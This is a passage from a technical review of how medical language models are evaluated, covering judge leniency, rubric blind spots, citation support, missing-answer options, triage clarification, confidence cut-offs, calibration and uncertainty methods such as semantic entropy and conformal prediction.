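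Averaging scores does not remove a judge's general leniency. The MeditronFO team found that Gemma-4-31B was more generous than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for individual conversations, and that the difference varied with the type of criterion. They concluded that they could not convert one judge's scores to the other's, so they compared models only under the same judge. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) also object that grading in tests like HealthBench depends on the evaluator. They built MR-Bench, a test based on hospital data, partly to avoid this.

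The choice of judge does not always matter much. In *MedRealMM*, three judges from different companies marked Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 200 cases, and their average scores differed by less than 3%. This suggests that clear criteria can keep judges' scores close, but the comparison covered only one model's replies. Published scores are safest to compare when they come from the same judge and the same version of the test.

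### Errors that a rubric does not anticipate

A rubric is also a fixed list, written before the reply, so it can leave out an error nobody expected, much as a list of answers can leave out the right one. Suppose the 0.68 reply in the abdominal example also tells the patient to take 100 grams of paracetamol, a hundred times a normal dose. None of the five criteria mentions paracetamol, so the score stays at 0.68.

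Farrow and colleagues tested this problem on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. They had o3 write replies, then used another model to make copies with one error each and no other changes. This second model had no access to the rubrics. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies and false reassurance. Twelve reviewers with clinical training checked 117 of the altered HealthBench replies, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

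The original and altered replies often got the same score. Rubrics worked best when a criterion required the judge to check the specific fact that was wrong, and worst when the error was an unexpected addition.

A separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false answers shows why rubrics should check specific facts. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. With very specific rubrics, the rate was 0.792 on the hardest pairs. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, the rate fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The correct answer scored strictly higher in about 77% of these pairs with those criteria and only 47% without them.

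More specific criteria take more work to write, and having a model write them saves effort. But a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. It also cites evidence that scores are too high when the same model writes the rubric and grades the answers. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes expert rubrics too, arguing that HealthBench's physicians chose criteria and points without a stated basis in medical evidence. It generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines instead.

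Grading with even an imperfect rubric seems better than asking a judge for a general impression. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a judge without a rubric gave too many high marks, partly because it favoured long replies and overlooked safety hazards.

### Checking an answer when someone uses it

Benchmark scores describe a model's average performance, but a doctor or patient needs to know whether one reply is right. Developers cannot write a rubric for every question users will ask, so the main alternative is to check the reply against sources.

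Many chatbots use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can then cite those documents for readers to check, but a citation can point to a real, reputable page that does not support the model's sentence.

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, measured how often the sources that models cite support their answers. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of replies were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the replies contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements were spread evenly, a reply with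 five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), so they must cluster in certain replies. These models are now old, and newer ones may cite more accurately.

An unsupported statement may still be true, because the model may have learned the fact in training and attached the wrong source. But a reader who trusts the citation can't tell whether the source supports the statement without opening it.

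Software can do some of this checking. McKinney and colleagues describe two tools, ACUEval and VeriFact, that split a text into claims and compare each with source material. VeriFact does this for documents such as the account of a hospital stay in a discharge summary. In the abdominal example, such a tool would separate "this could be appendicitis" from "take 100 grams of paracetamol", look up each claim and flag the second.

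Farrow and colleagues found that fact checks with retrieval caught some of the inserted errors that rubrics had missed, but also flagged some of the original replies. Even a low false alarm rate becomes a problem in a long reply. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a reply with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). Doctors who see a warning on most correct replies may start to ignore the warnings.

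Checking claims also cannot detect what a reply leaves out. If the reply never mentions pregnancy, there is no claim about pregnancy to check, and every sentence can pass even though the advice is unsafe. A rubric can catch that omission if its author thought of it, so developers have good reason to use both methods when testing a chatbot before release.

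## When the right answer is not on the list

A model that must choose from a list of answers will pick one even when all of them are wrong, and it can give that answer a high probability. The right answer may be a diagnosis that the developer left out, or a question to ask the patient before giving any advice.

### How a poor fit becomes a high probability

Suppose a diagnostic tool offers kidney stone, gastroenteritis, Crohn's disease and gallstones as options in the abdominal case, but not appendicitis. If a developer asks the model about each option separately, it might give low "yes" probabilities of 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

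To get probabilities over the list, a program divides each number by the total, a step known as normalization. With $q_k$ as the separate probability for option $k$, the result for kidney stone is

$$p_1 = \frac{q_1}{\sum_j q_j} = \frac{0.06}{0.06+0.03+0.02+0.01} = 0.50.$$

The other three get 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. A doctor who reads "kidney stone, 50%" would probably take it seriously, although the model's separate answer was 6%.

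Both figures can be correct. The 6% is the probability that the patient has a kidney stone, and the 50% is the probability of a kidney stone if the patient has exactly one of the four listed conditions. The separate answers left an 88% probability for something else, which normalization removed. A second patient with separate probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08 would get the same 50%, even though the list almost certainly contains that patient's diagnosis.

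The softmax has the same problem. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gave option A a probability of 0.64. Subtracting 5 from every score multiplies every exponential by $e^{-5}$. This factor cancels out, so option A still gets 0.64.

A developer could add up the separate probabilities and send the case to a doctor when the total is low. This would work only if the separate answers were accurate. If a model gave each of four wrong diagnoses a probability of 0.25, the total would be 1 and the developer would get no warning. In a nonmedical test with 28 possible emotions, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev and two open models answered "yes" too often. They point out that Jev answers each question without the information that only one or two emotions usually apply. Du and colleagues also had models consider each option separately, but then normalized the answers, which discards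 the total.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

Researchers can test whether models notice a missing answer by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 MedQA questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them.

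All six models did worse on the altered versions of these 68 questions, with drops of 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points, even though the prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Bedi and colleagues see the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that models avoid "none of the above" because it is rarely the right answer in exams. The test results fit both explanations.

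Du and colleagues ran a much larger version in 2026, with 2,382 questions and 23 models that had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. Some of the results were:

| Model | Right option listed | Right option replaced | Replaced, counting only questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 77.6% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
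| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.9% | 69.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| D3-27B | 82.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |

The last column is the most worrying. It covers questions that Jev answered correctly when the right answer was listed, yet Jev chose a wrong answer about three times in ten once the right one was removed. Higher accuracy on the original questions did not help much. D3-27B led Jev by almost five points on those questions, but by about one point after the right answers were removed.

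Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable. Bedi and colleagues had to drop 32 of their 100 questions, presumably because one of the remaining options was a reasonable second choice. Du and colleagues chose datasets with clearly different options, but one of the four was MedQA. If 32% of its questions had the same flaw, they could account for up to 8 points of the average drop, since each dataset counts for a quarter of the average. The problem is less likely in the dataset where the options are appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, because a patient with one of these rarely has another.

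In both tests, "none" is the right answer to every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. A useful test also needs questions where "none" is wrong.

### Lists that miss the diagnosis by accident

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) used 70 diagnostic cases, mostly published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. The options for each case were 5 to 18 diagnoses that AI systems had suggested in an earlier study. In 18 cases, about a quarter of the total, none of the options was right, even though no one had removed the correct answer on purpose.

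The team then added "None of the above" to every list:

| Model | Chose "none" when it was right (18 cases) | Chose "none" when it was wrong (52 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Clef | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 | 2 |
| Laya | 9 | 32 |

Laya chose "none" most often when the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but it chose "none" even more often when the right diagnosis was there, and its accuracy on the original lists was no better than chance. GPT-6 Luna was the only model that chose "none" solely when that was correct, but it missed 14 of the 18 cases where the diagnosis was missing. The sample is small, so even a score of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

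That is still far below the 66% that Jev achieved in the test by Du and colleagues. The wrong options probably explain much of the difference. Many options in the larger test were easy to reject, such as a skull fracture for a patient with pneumonia. In the rheumatology cases, every option was a diagnosis that some AI system had identified as plausible for that patient. A carefully written list of similar diseases may therefore make a missing answer harder to notice than a careless list would.

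The probabilities were of some help in spotting lists without a right option. On the original lists, Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90 in 13 of the 52 cases with a right option, but in only 1 of the 18 without one. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 22 and 1. When no option fits well, the probability often spreads over several. But a doctor who sees this spread cannot tell whether the case is hard or the list is incomplete.

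Adding "None of the above" did little harm. Jev, Clef and GPT-6 Luna each got one fewer case right out of 52, and GPT-6 Sol got three more. Developers therefore have little reason to leave the option out, but they can't rely on a model to choose it when every other option is wrong.

### "Abstain" and "I don't know"

"None of the above" means that no listed option is right. A developer can also offer an option to abstain, which lets the model decline to answer even when the right option is listed. Du and colleagues added this option to 2,501 questions. Jev abstained on about 4.5% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than its original accuracy on the full set. If its original answers to the questions it skipped had all been wrong, accuracy would have risen by about 3.5 points.

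Jev's small gain came only from leaving questions out. On the questions it still answered, it scored 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than it had before the option was added. Kev-4B, a small decision model, gained 4.1 points but abstained on 23.9% of the questions. It was also one of the two models whose accuracy rose in the replacement test, so it may be more likely than the others to choose any option of this kind.

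MetaMedQA, a test by Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), has 1,373 exam-style questions with six options each: four ordinary answers, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For 277 questions, including malformed ones and 100 about a fictional organ, none of the four ordinary answers is right. The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 of these and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, they concluded that models have trouble recognizing the limits of their knowledge and noticing when a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

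In *Jev in Medicine*, Jev chose "I don't know" for 10.5% of the 162 questions whose right answer was not listed, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 8.6%. Jev therefore missed 145 of them and GPT-6 Sol missed 148. These misses make up 42% of all Jev's errors on the test and 62% of GPT-6 Sol's. Overall accuracy alone would not show a hospital that GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, made most of its errors by choosing an answer when the right one was not listed.

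The weakness is not specific to decision models. GPT-6 Sol could reason before choosing and still did no better than Jev. It also did no better on PubMedQA, where it chose "maybe" for 14 of the 55 inconclusive studies, compared with Jev's 15. One likely reason is that exams reward guessing. A wrong guess is usually penalized no more than "I don't know", and models use cues in the options to score well above chance, even on questions about a fictional organ.

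*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with two GPT models, argues that noticing a missing answer, noticing an unanswerable question and having well-placed confidence may be separate abilities. Jev's results fit this idea. Jev chose "none" for about two-thirds of the altered questions in one study, but "I don't know" for only a tenth of the unanswerable questions in another. A developer would need to test each kind of option separately.

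### Asking whether the information is enough

In triage, the right answer is sometimes to ask the patient for more information. You et al. tested whether models choose that action when they should. They gave five models 135 stages from CARE-Bench, with its four actions as the options. Asking was the right action at 37 of these stages.

Jev chose to ask at only 3 of the 37 stages where it should have. DeepSeek Flash also asked at 3, GPT-5.6 Luna at 4, GPT-5.6 Sol at 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at none. All five had reasoning turned off or reduced to a minimum. Jev did much better with emergencies, recognizing 22 of 26. Of its 63 errors, 34 were recommendations for care at stages where it should have asked first.

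Jev's probabilities nevertheless had the lowest Brier score of the five models, at 0.610, so a developer choosing by that score alone would pick a model that almost never asks.

You et al. then asked Jev, as a separate question, whether the information was sufficient to choose a care action now or whether clarification was needed first. With a cut-off of 0.5, Jev now recognized 36 of the 37 stages where information was missing. But it also requested more information at 54 of the 98 stages where the patient had already said enough, so only 40% of its requests were necessary.

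The improvement came from asking separately. Jev gave almost the same results with its yes/no format (Noul) as with an ordinary choice between two options. The wording mattered more than the format. Rephrasing the first sentence of the yes/no version changed 15 of the 135 decisions. False alarms fell from 53 to 40, and Jev still found 34 of the 37 stages.

A cut-off of 0.5 was also a poor choice. You and colleagues used other CARE-Bench cases to choose the cut-off that caught the most missing information while keeping false alarms at or below 10%. On the 135 test stages, this cut-off caught 26 of the 37 with missing information but raised 15 false alarms, a rate of 15%, so a cut-off may not perform the same even on similar cases. They chose a cut-off in the same way for the probability that Jev gave to "ask" in the original four-action list, and it caught 17 of the 37 with 16 false alarms.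 The four-action probabilities therefore contained useful information about when to ask, even though "ask" was rarely the most probable action.

A rough calculation shows what these choices mean for a whole triage tool. With the four-action list, Jev chose the right action at 69 of the 98 stages with enough information. Suppose it keeps that success rate at the stages where it goes on to recommend care:

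| Design | Needed requests made (of 37) | Unneeded requests (of 98) | Right actions (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, most probable one wins | 3 | 1 | 72 |
| Four actions, tuned cut-off for "ask" | 17 | 16 | about 75 |
| Separate question, cut-off 0.5 | 36 | 54 | about 67 |
| Separate question, tuned cut-off | 26 | 15 | about 84 |

By this estimate, the separate question lowers the tool's overall accuracy with the default cut-off but clearly raises it with a tuned one. The count gives all errors equal weight, even though an unneeded question takes most patients a minute and advice based on too little information could send someone home with appendicitis. A developer might therefore accept more false alarms than the last row shows. But if a patient already needs urgent care, the tool should give that advice before asking questions.

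The wording of the label may matter too. In a second test, You and colleagues used 453 HealthBench conversations about possible emergencies, which models had to label as an emergency, not an emergency, or an emergency only if certain conditions apply. Jev correctly labeled 85.6% of the conditional cases, more than any of the other four models, but it also gave the conditional label to 61 of the 134 conversations that were not emergencies. The two tests differ in several ways, but one plausible reason for the better result is that the conditional label lets a model give advice while indicating that information is missing. A triage list could include an action such as "see a doctor this week, but go to hospital now if the pain moves or you develop a fever".

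These results come from a small number of reconstructed cases. Whether a patient has given enough information is also a matter of judgment. GPT-5.5 drafted the CARE-Bench labels, a public health PhD candidate screened the cases it flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgment. Experienced triage nurses might judge differently what counts as enough, which would change the number of false alarms.

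### Whether free text solves the problem

A model that writes its own reply can ask a question at any time, but the original CARE-Bench experiments suggest that models often don't ask when they should. Hua and colleagues had 11 models write replies at 269 stages, 74 of which called for more information. When the models received only the patient's words, they requested it as the main action in 19.0% of these cases. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, the share rose to 33.5%.

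The most common error was recommending a nonurgent appointment too early. With the instruction, this happened in 338 of 814 replies (42%) at stages where the model should have asked for more information. Hua and colleagues point out that such advice can end the conversation before the patient mentions how long the symptoms have lasted or another relevant illness.

Free text still did better than the four-action list, where the five models in the study by You and colleagues asked in only 20 of 185 cases (11%). Free text did worse than Jev with a separate question and a tuned cut-off, which found 70%. About 63% of Jev's requests in that version were necessary, compared with 72% for the free-text models with the instruction, so Jev did not reach 70% just by always asking. The comparison is loose because the models differed and the 135 stages are only half of the set that Hua and colleagues used.

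The free-text figures also depend on how the researchers scored the replies. A judge model reduced each reply to one action, so a reply that gave advice and then asked three questions could count as advice. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 95% and the other with 85%, and both had the most trouble with replies that combined questions and low-risk advice. Replies were also limited to 300 tokens, which may have affected 14% of those without the instruction and 4% of those with it. Models often put their questions last, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in its reply to the dizzy user, so the limit could have cut some questions off.

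CARE-Bench and HealthBench differ more deeply on replies like that one, which mix advice, warnings and questions. CARE-Bench treats the mix as a failure to make the next step clear, while HealthBench would accept such conditional advice in an emergency conversation if the conditions are relevant. A patient who never answers the questions is better off with the warnings, but one too dizzy to read a long message may be better off with one short question. Neither benchmark measured what patients did next.

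Without the instruction, only about a third of the models' requests for information came at stages where more information was needed. The instruction made these requests more accurate, but it also made the models recommend self-care less often when it was the right answer, with recall falling from 54.7% to 45.3%.

Models do much better once they have all the information. On the public test cases, average accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% over all stages and 73.9% at the final stage, when the patient had disclosed everything. The models handled every stage of a case correctly only 34.9% of the time. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found a similar pattern in a study published in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that they gave 21 models 29 clinical cases, with the information provided in sequence. According to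 Technology Networks, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but the models often failed to produce a good list of possible diagnoses earlier on. This failure is also a risk for developers who plan to have a language model write the options for a decision model.

Current models can ask good questions when the task clearly calls for them. In KlinikeBench, where models had to interview a simulated patient, Claude Opus 5 covered about 90% of the required topics. In CARE-Bench, models had no instruction to interview the patient and had to recognize for themselves that a short message did not contain enough information. Most of the time, they gave advice instead of asking questions.

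## Whether a model's confidence shows which answers to withhold

A model that often makes mistakes can still be useful if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Developers can then set a confidence cut-off, use the answers that meet it and withhold the rest for a doctor to review. The share of answers they use is called the retained share. A higher cut-off usually means fewer errors among the retained answers but more answers for the doctor to review.

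### A cut-off of 0.90 on exam questions

Freyer and colleagues tested whether confidence shows which answers to withhold, using 13 decision models on the 1,273 MedQA questions. At a confidence cut-off of 0.90, one of the models, Jev, retained 877 answers, of which 15 were wrong. The 396 withheld answers, which a doctor would review, included the other 134 of its 149 errors. The error rate was therefore 34% among withheld answers and 1.7% among retained ones.

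The same cut-off gave very different results for other models:

| Model | Answers retained | Errors among them | Error rate | Share of all errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 877 (69%) | 15 | 1.71% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 979 (77%) | 26 | 2.66% | 81% |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 963 (76%) | 29 | 3.01% | 81% |
| Kev 4B | 199 (16%) | 6 | 3.02% | 99% |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 (80%) | 110 | 10.82% | 50% |
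| Solar Decide Flash | 752 (59%) | 96 | 12.77% | 72% |

Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, but it was rarely confident, so few of its retained answers were wrong. A doctor would have to review 84% of its answers. Solar Decide was 15 percentage points more accurate than Kev 4B, but half of its wrong answers passed the confidence cut-off.

A hospital could not tell from the probabilities alone that Jev's retained answers were more accurate than Solar Decide's. The retained answers had an average probability of 0.982 for Jev and 0.979 for Solar Decide, but 98.3% of Jev's were right, compared with 89.2% of Solar Decide's.

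AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, without using a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 13 models ranged from 0.766 to 0.901, with Jev among the best. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though no answer would then reach 0.90.

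The right cut-off depends on the harm of an error, $C_e$, and the cost of a review, $C_r$. If a review always catches the error, using an answer with probability $p$ without review makes sense when $(1-p)\,C_e \le C_r$, or

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If an error is 50 times as bad as a review, the model should withhold answers with confidence below 0.98. This cut-off is right only if the model is well calibrated, and Solar Decide's retained answers were wrong about five times as often as their probabilities implied.

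Doctors also make mistakes when they review answers. If they corrected every error among Jev's 396 withheld answers, only the 15 errors in its retained answers would be left. If they got 10% of the withheld questions wrong, the total would be about 55. GPT-6.1 Sol made 40 errors on the same questions without review, so a more accurate model could be safer than a less accurate one with a cut-off.

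### The same cut-off on other medical tasks

Jev's results were much worse outside this exam. On the pooled cases from Du and colleagues' 15 medical datasets, Jev 1.13 retained 42.3% of its answers at the same cut-off, and only 79.4% of those were right. About one in five retained answers was wrong, compared with one in 58 on MedQA.

A confidence cut-off can fail badly. On the vital signs recorded during surgery, Jev did no better than a coin toss, yet it gave 265 of its 334 answers a probability of at least 0.90. Only 171 of the 334 were right, so at least 94 of the 265 high-confidence answers were wrong.

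Using confidence to decide which answers to withhold also works less well on difficult diagnoses. In *Jev in Medicine*, 93.4% of the answers Jev retained on MetaMedQA's exam questions were right. On the difficult diagnoses in DiagnosisArena, Jev retained only 17.3% of its answers, and 75.9% of those were right.

These comparisons mix specialties and kinds of question, whereas Madrid-García and colleagues kept to rheumatology. On 172 exam questions, asked in Spanish and in English, Jev's average probability was within two percentage points of its accuracy. It retained about three-quarters of its answers in each language, and 98.5% of those retained were right.

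On the 52 rheumatology cases with the right diagnosis on the list, Jev was clearly overconfident overall, with an average probability of 0.659 but an accuracy of 50.0%. It retained 13 answers above the cut-off, and two of them were wrong. With so few answers, the true accuracy above the cut-off could be anywhere from 58% to 96%.

GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on the exam, by 5 to 6 percentage points, and overconfident on the cases, by about 7. Raising its probabilities to correct this underconfidence on the exam would have made it even more overconfident on the cases.

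### Scoring each option separately

Developers can also change how they obtain the probabilities. Du and colleagues compared Jev's ordinary probabilities with option-wise scoring, in which the model answers a yes/no question about each option and a program normalizes the results.

Option-wise scoring raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.2% among the 20% of Jev 1.13's answers with the highest confidence. At a confidence cut-off of 0.90, it raised the accuracy of retained answers much more, from 79.4% to 97.0%, but the retained share fell from 42.3% to 18.8%, and a smaller set of high-confidence answers is usually more accurate anyway. The 20% comparison is fairer because it keeps the same number of answers under both methods.

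The results for D3-27B show that a fixed cut-off can be misleading. Option-wise scoring lowered accuracy among the 20% of answers with the highest confidence from 97.9% to 91.5%, increasing errors from 36 to 148 in the same number of answers. At a cut-off of 0.90, however, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.4%, so option-wise scoring appeared to help this model too.

Jev may have improved partly because its ordinary probabilities were too extreme. Jev 1.13 gave 1,819 answers a probability of exactly 1, and 102 of them were wrong, so even the highest possible cut-off would not have withheld those errors. Option-wise scoring gave no answer a probability of 1.

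Some of the improvement also came from retaining answers to easier tasks. At 0.90 with option-wise scoring, 70% to 78% of Jev's retained answers came from two datasets on which it was already more than 94% accurate. None came from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions. A hospital that uses Jev for a single task might therefore see a smaller benefit.

Normalization matters because probabilities from separate questions often do not sum to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about 160 items, 60 of them from PubMedQA, that each had three possible labels. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the three "yes" probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. Jev's yes/no probability for a label also differed by an average of 0.09 from the probability it gave the same label in a choice question, a gap that could move an answer across a cut-off.

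### When a measured cut-off stops working

If a hospital tests a model on its own patients and chooses a confidence cut-off, that cut-off may not keep working. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, found several ways this can go wrong in 13 systems, including Jev, GPT-6 Luna and several open models. They used simple tasks with a known probability, such as giving the probability that a token drawn at random from a bag is red. If 12 of the 20 tokens in the bag are red, the right answer is 0.6.

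They compared each model's probability with five cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. A decision was wrong if the model's probability and the true one fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. The baseline ignored the contents of each bag and treated all the colours as equally likely, and it used similar rules for the other tasks. It got 13.9% of decisions wrong.

GPT-6 Luna got 0.1% of decisions wrong with yes/no questions and 16.5% wrong with choice questions, which is worse than a baseline that ignores the text. Three of the 13 systems did worse than this baseline with both formats.

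The more accurate format varied across tasks and runs. Four systems were more accurate with yes/no questions on one task and with choice questions on another. Liquid's d1-ultra was more accurate with yes/no questions in its first run. In two further runs about 11 days later, under the same model name, it was more accurate with choice questions in one and showed no clear difference in the other. Updates can also have large effects, as when the average error of Jev's choice probabilities on the bags fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14.

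Option-wise scoring did not transfer reliably either. It reduced the errors of ten systems on the bags, but when the target was how 100 people had labelled a pair of sentences, it increased the errors of five, including GPT-6 Luna.

These tasks involve simple arithmetic and everyday language, so the error rates may not carry over to medicine. But similar errors would be harder to notice in medicine, because nobody knows the true probability for a particular patient. Adding up the probabilities is a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the sum of $k$ probabilities for mutually exclusive options differs from 1 by $D$, their average error is at least $D/k$. Jev's probabilities for three labels summed to 1.14 on average, so their average error was at least about 0.05. A sum of exactly 1 does not show that the probabilities are correct, because the model could still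 have favoured the wrong option.

When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether a patient had given enough information, its probabilities had a binary Brier score of 0.212. A baseline that gave every patient the same probability, based on how often information was missing in the development cases, scored 0.199, which was not clearly different. Jev's probabilities still worked fairly well with a tuned cut-off, so they ranked the stages usefully despite being poorly calibrated.

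### Correcting probabilities with local data

When a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, a hospital can often correct the probabilities using its own records. Lee and colleagues tested this with MedJev, an open decision model that runs on a laptop. Its calibration error was 0.028 to 0.063 on three sets of medical questions. But when it predicted deaths during hospital stays, its average probability was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of patients died.

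Its ranking was nevertheless very good, with an AUROC of 0.926. Lee and colleagues therefore left the model alone and fitted a correction with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to local patients with known outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. For example, $a = 1$ and $b = -2.83$ would turn 0.312 into 0.026 and 0.80 into 0.19. As long as $a$ is positive, the correction keeps patients in the same order of risk.

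With 50 labelled patients, the calibration error for deaths fell from 0.286 to about 0.03, but an average error of that size is still about as large as the death rate. A group of 50 patients would also include only one or two deaths on average. The best reported calibration error was 0.007.

The temperature correction has to be based on cases similar to those the model will answer. When Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev's temperature using MedQA training questions and applied that setting to DiagnosisArena, the calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

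### Confidence in free text

A free-text reply has no single probability of being right, because the model's probabilities apply to its wording. The probability of the whole reply also falls as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token reply has a probability of 0.60 and a 50-token reply 0.08, even if both are correct. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the result still depends on the wording.

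The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. This gives no guarantee, because the stated confidence may not match how often the model is right. Madrid-García and colleagues note that in the original free-text version of their rheumatology test, every system's stated confidence exceeded its diagnostic accuracy.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If seven of ten replies about the patient with abdominal symptoms suggest appendicitis, two a kidney stone and one gastroenteritis, the agreement is 70%. *Large language model uncertainty proxies* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with stated confidence and token probabilities on questions about diagnosis and treatment. Of the three, agreement best separated right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence was consistently too high.

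Counting agreement requires someone to decide which replies mean the same thing. Semantic entropy automates this step. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on a method that three of them had introduced in 2023. For short answers, it works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times, for example ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
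2. A language model checks whether two answers each imply the other. If they do, they count as having the same meaning.
3. A program groups the answers by meaning and estimates the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers.
4. The program calculates the entropy, $H = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$. A higher value means that the answers disagree more.

In the abdominal example, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

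$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. A developer could withhold answers when the entropy is above a chosen value. For longer replies, the method splits the text into claims and generates questions to test each one.

Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. One of the tasks used biomedical questions, but the models are now old. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested the method on questions from a British specialist exam in obstetrics and gynaecology. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for a measure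 based on token probabilities. But grouping the answers by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases, which suggests that medical answers are hard to sort this way.

Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can guarantee that an answer is right. Both rely on a model's wrong answers varying more than its right ones, so they miss errors that the model repeats. Such errors were common in the rheumatology cases, although the models there chose from a list. GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning got 12 of the 52 cases wrong in its first run but changed its answer in only six cases over three runs, so it gave the same wrong answer all three times in at least six cases. GPT-6 Luna's decision model never changed an answer, so it repeated all 19 of its errors.

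### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods can give a mathematical guarantee, but it is easy to misread. For a fixed list of answers, a common version returns a set of possible answers instead of one. A developer first collects $n$ cases with known answers and scores each one as $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. To include the right answer at least 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, which is the 90th score when there are 99 cases.

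If the 90th score is 0.85, the system returns the set of options with a probability of at least 0.15. For the abdominal patient, the probabilities were 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the set would contain appendicitis and kidney stone. A doctor could review every case with more than one answer in its set.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will often return long sets. It requires new patients and earlier cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix of patients and questions. The right answer also has to be on the list. If it is missing for more than 10% of patients, no set of listed answers can include it 90% of the time.

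The 90% is an average over all patients, and the rate can be much lower for those whose answers skip review. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single answer, which skips review, and nine of those answers are wrong. The other 40 get longer sets, and one of those sets misses the right answer. The sets still include the right answer for 90% of all patients, but 15% of the answers that skip review are wrong.

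A developer who wants a limit on errors among retained answers has to measure those errors directly. For Jev on MedQA, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate above the cut-off is about 1.0% to 2.8%. Small tests leave much more doubt. GPT-6 Sol made no errors in 23 retained answers on the rheumatology cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 retained answers without an error. These limits also apply only to patients similar to those tested.

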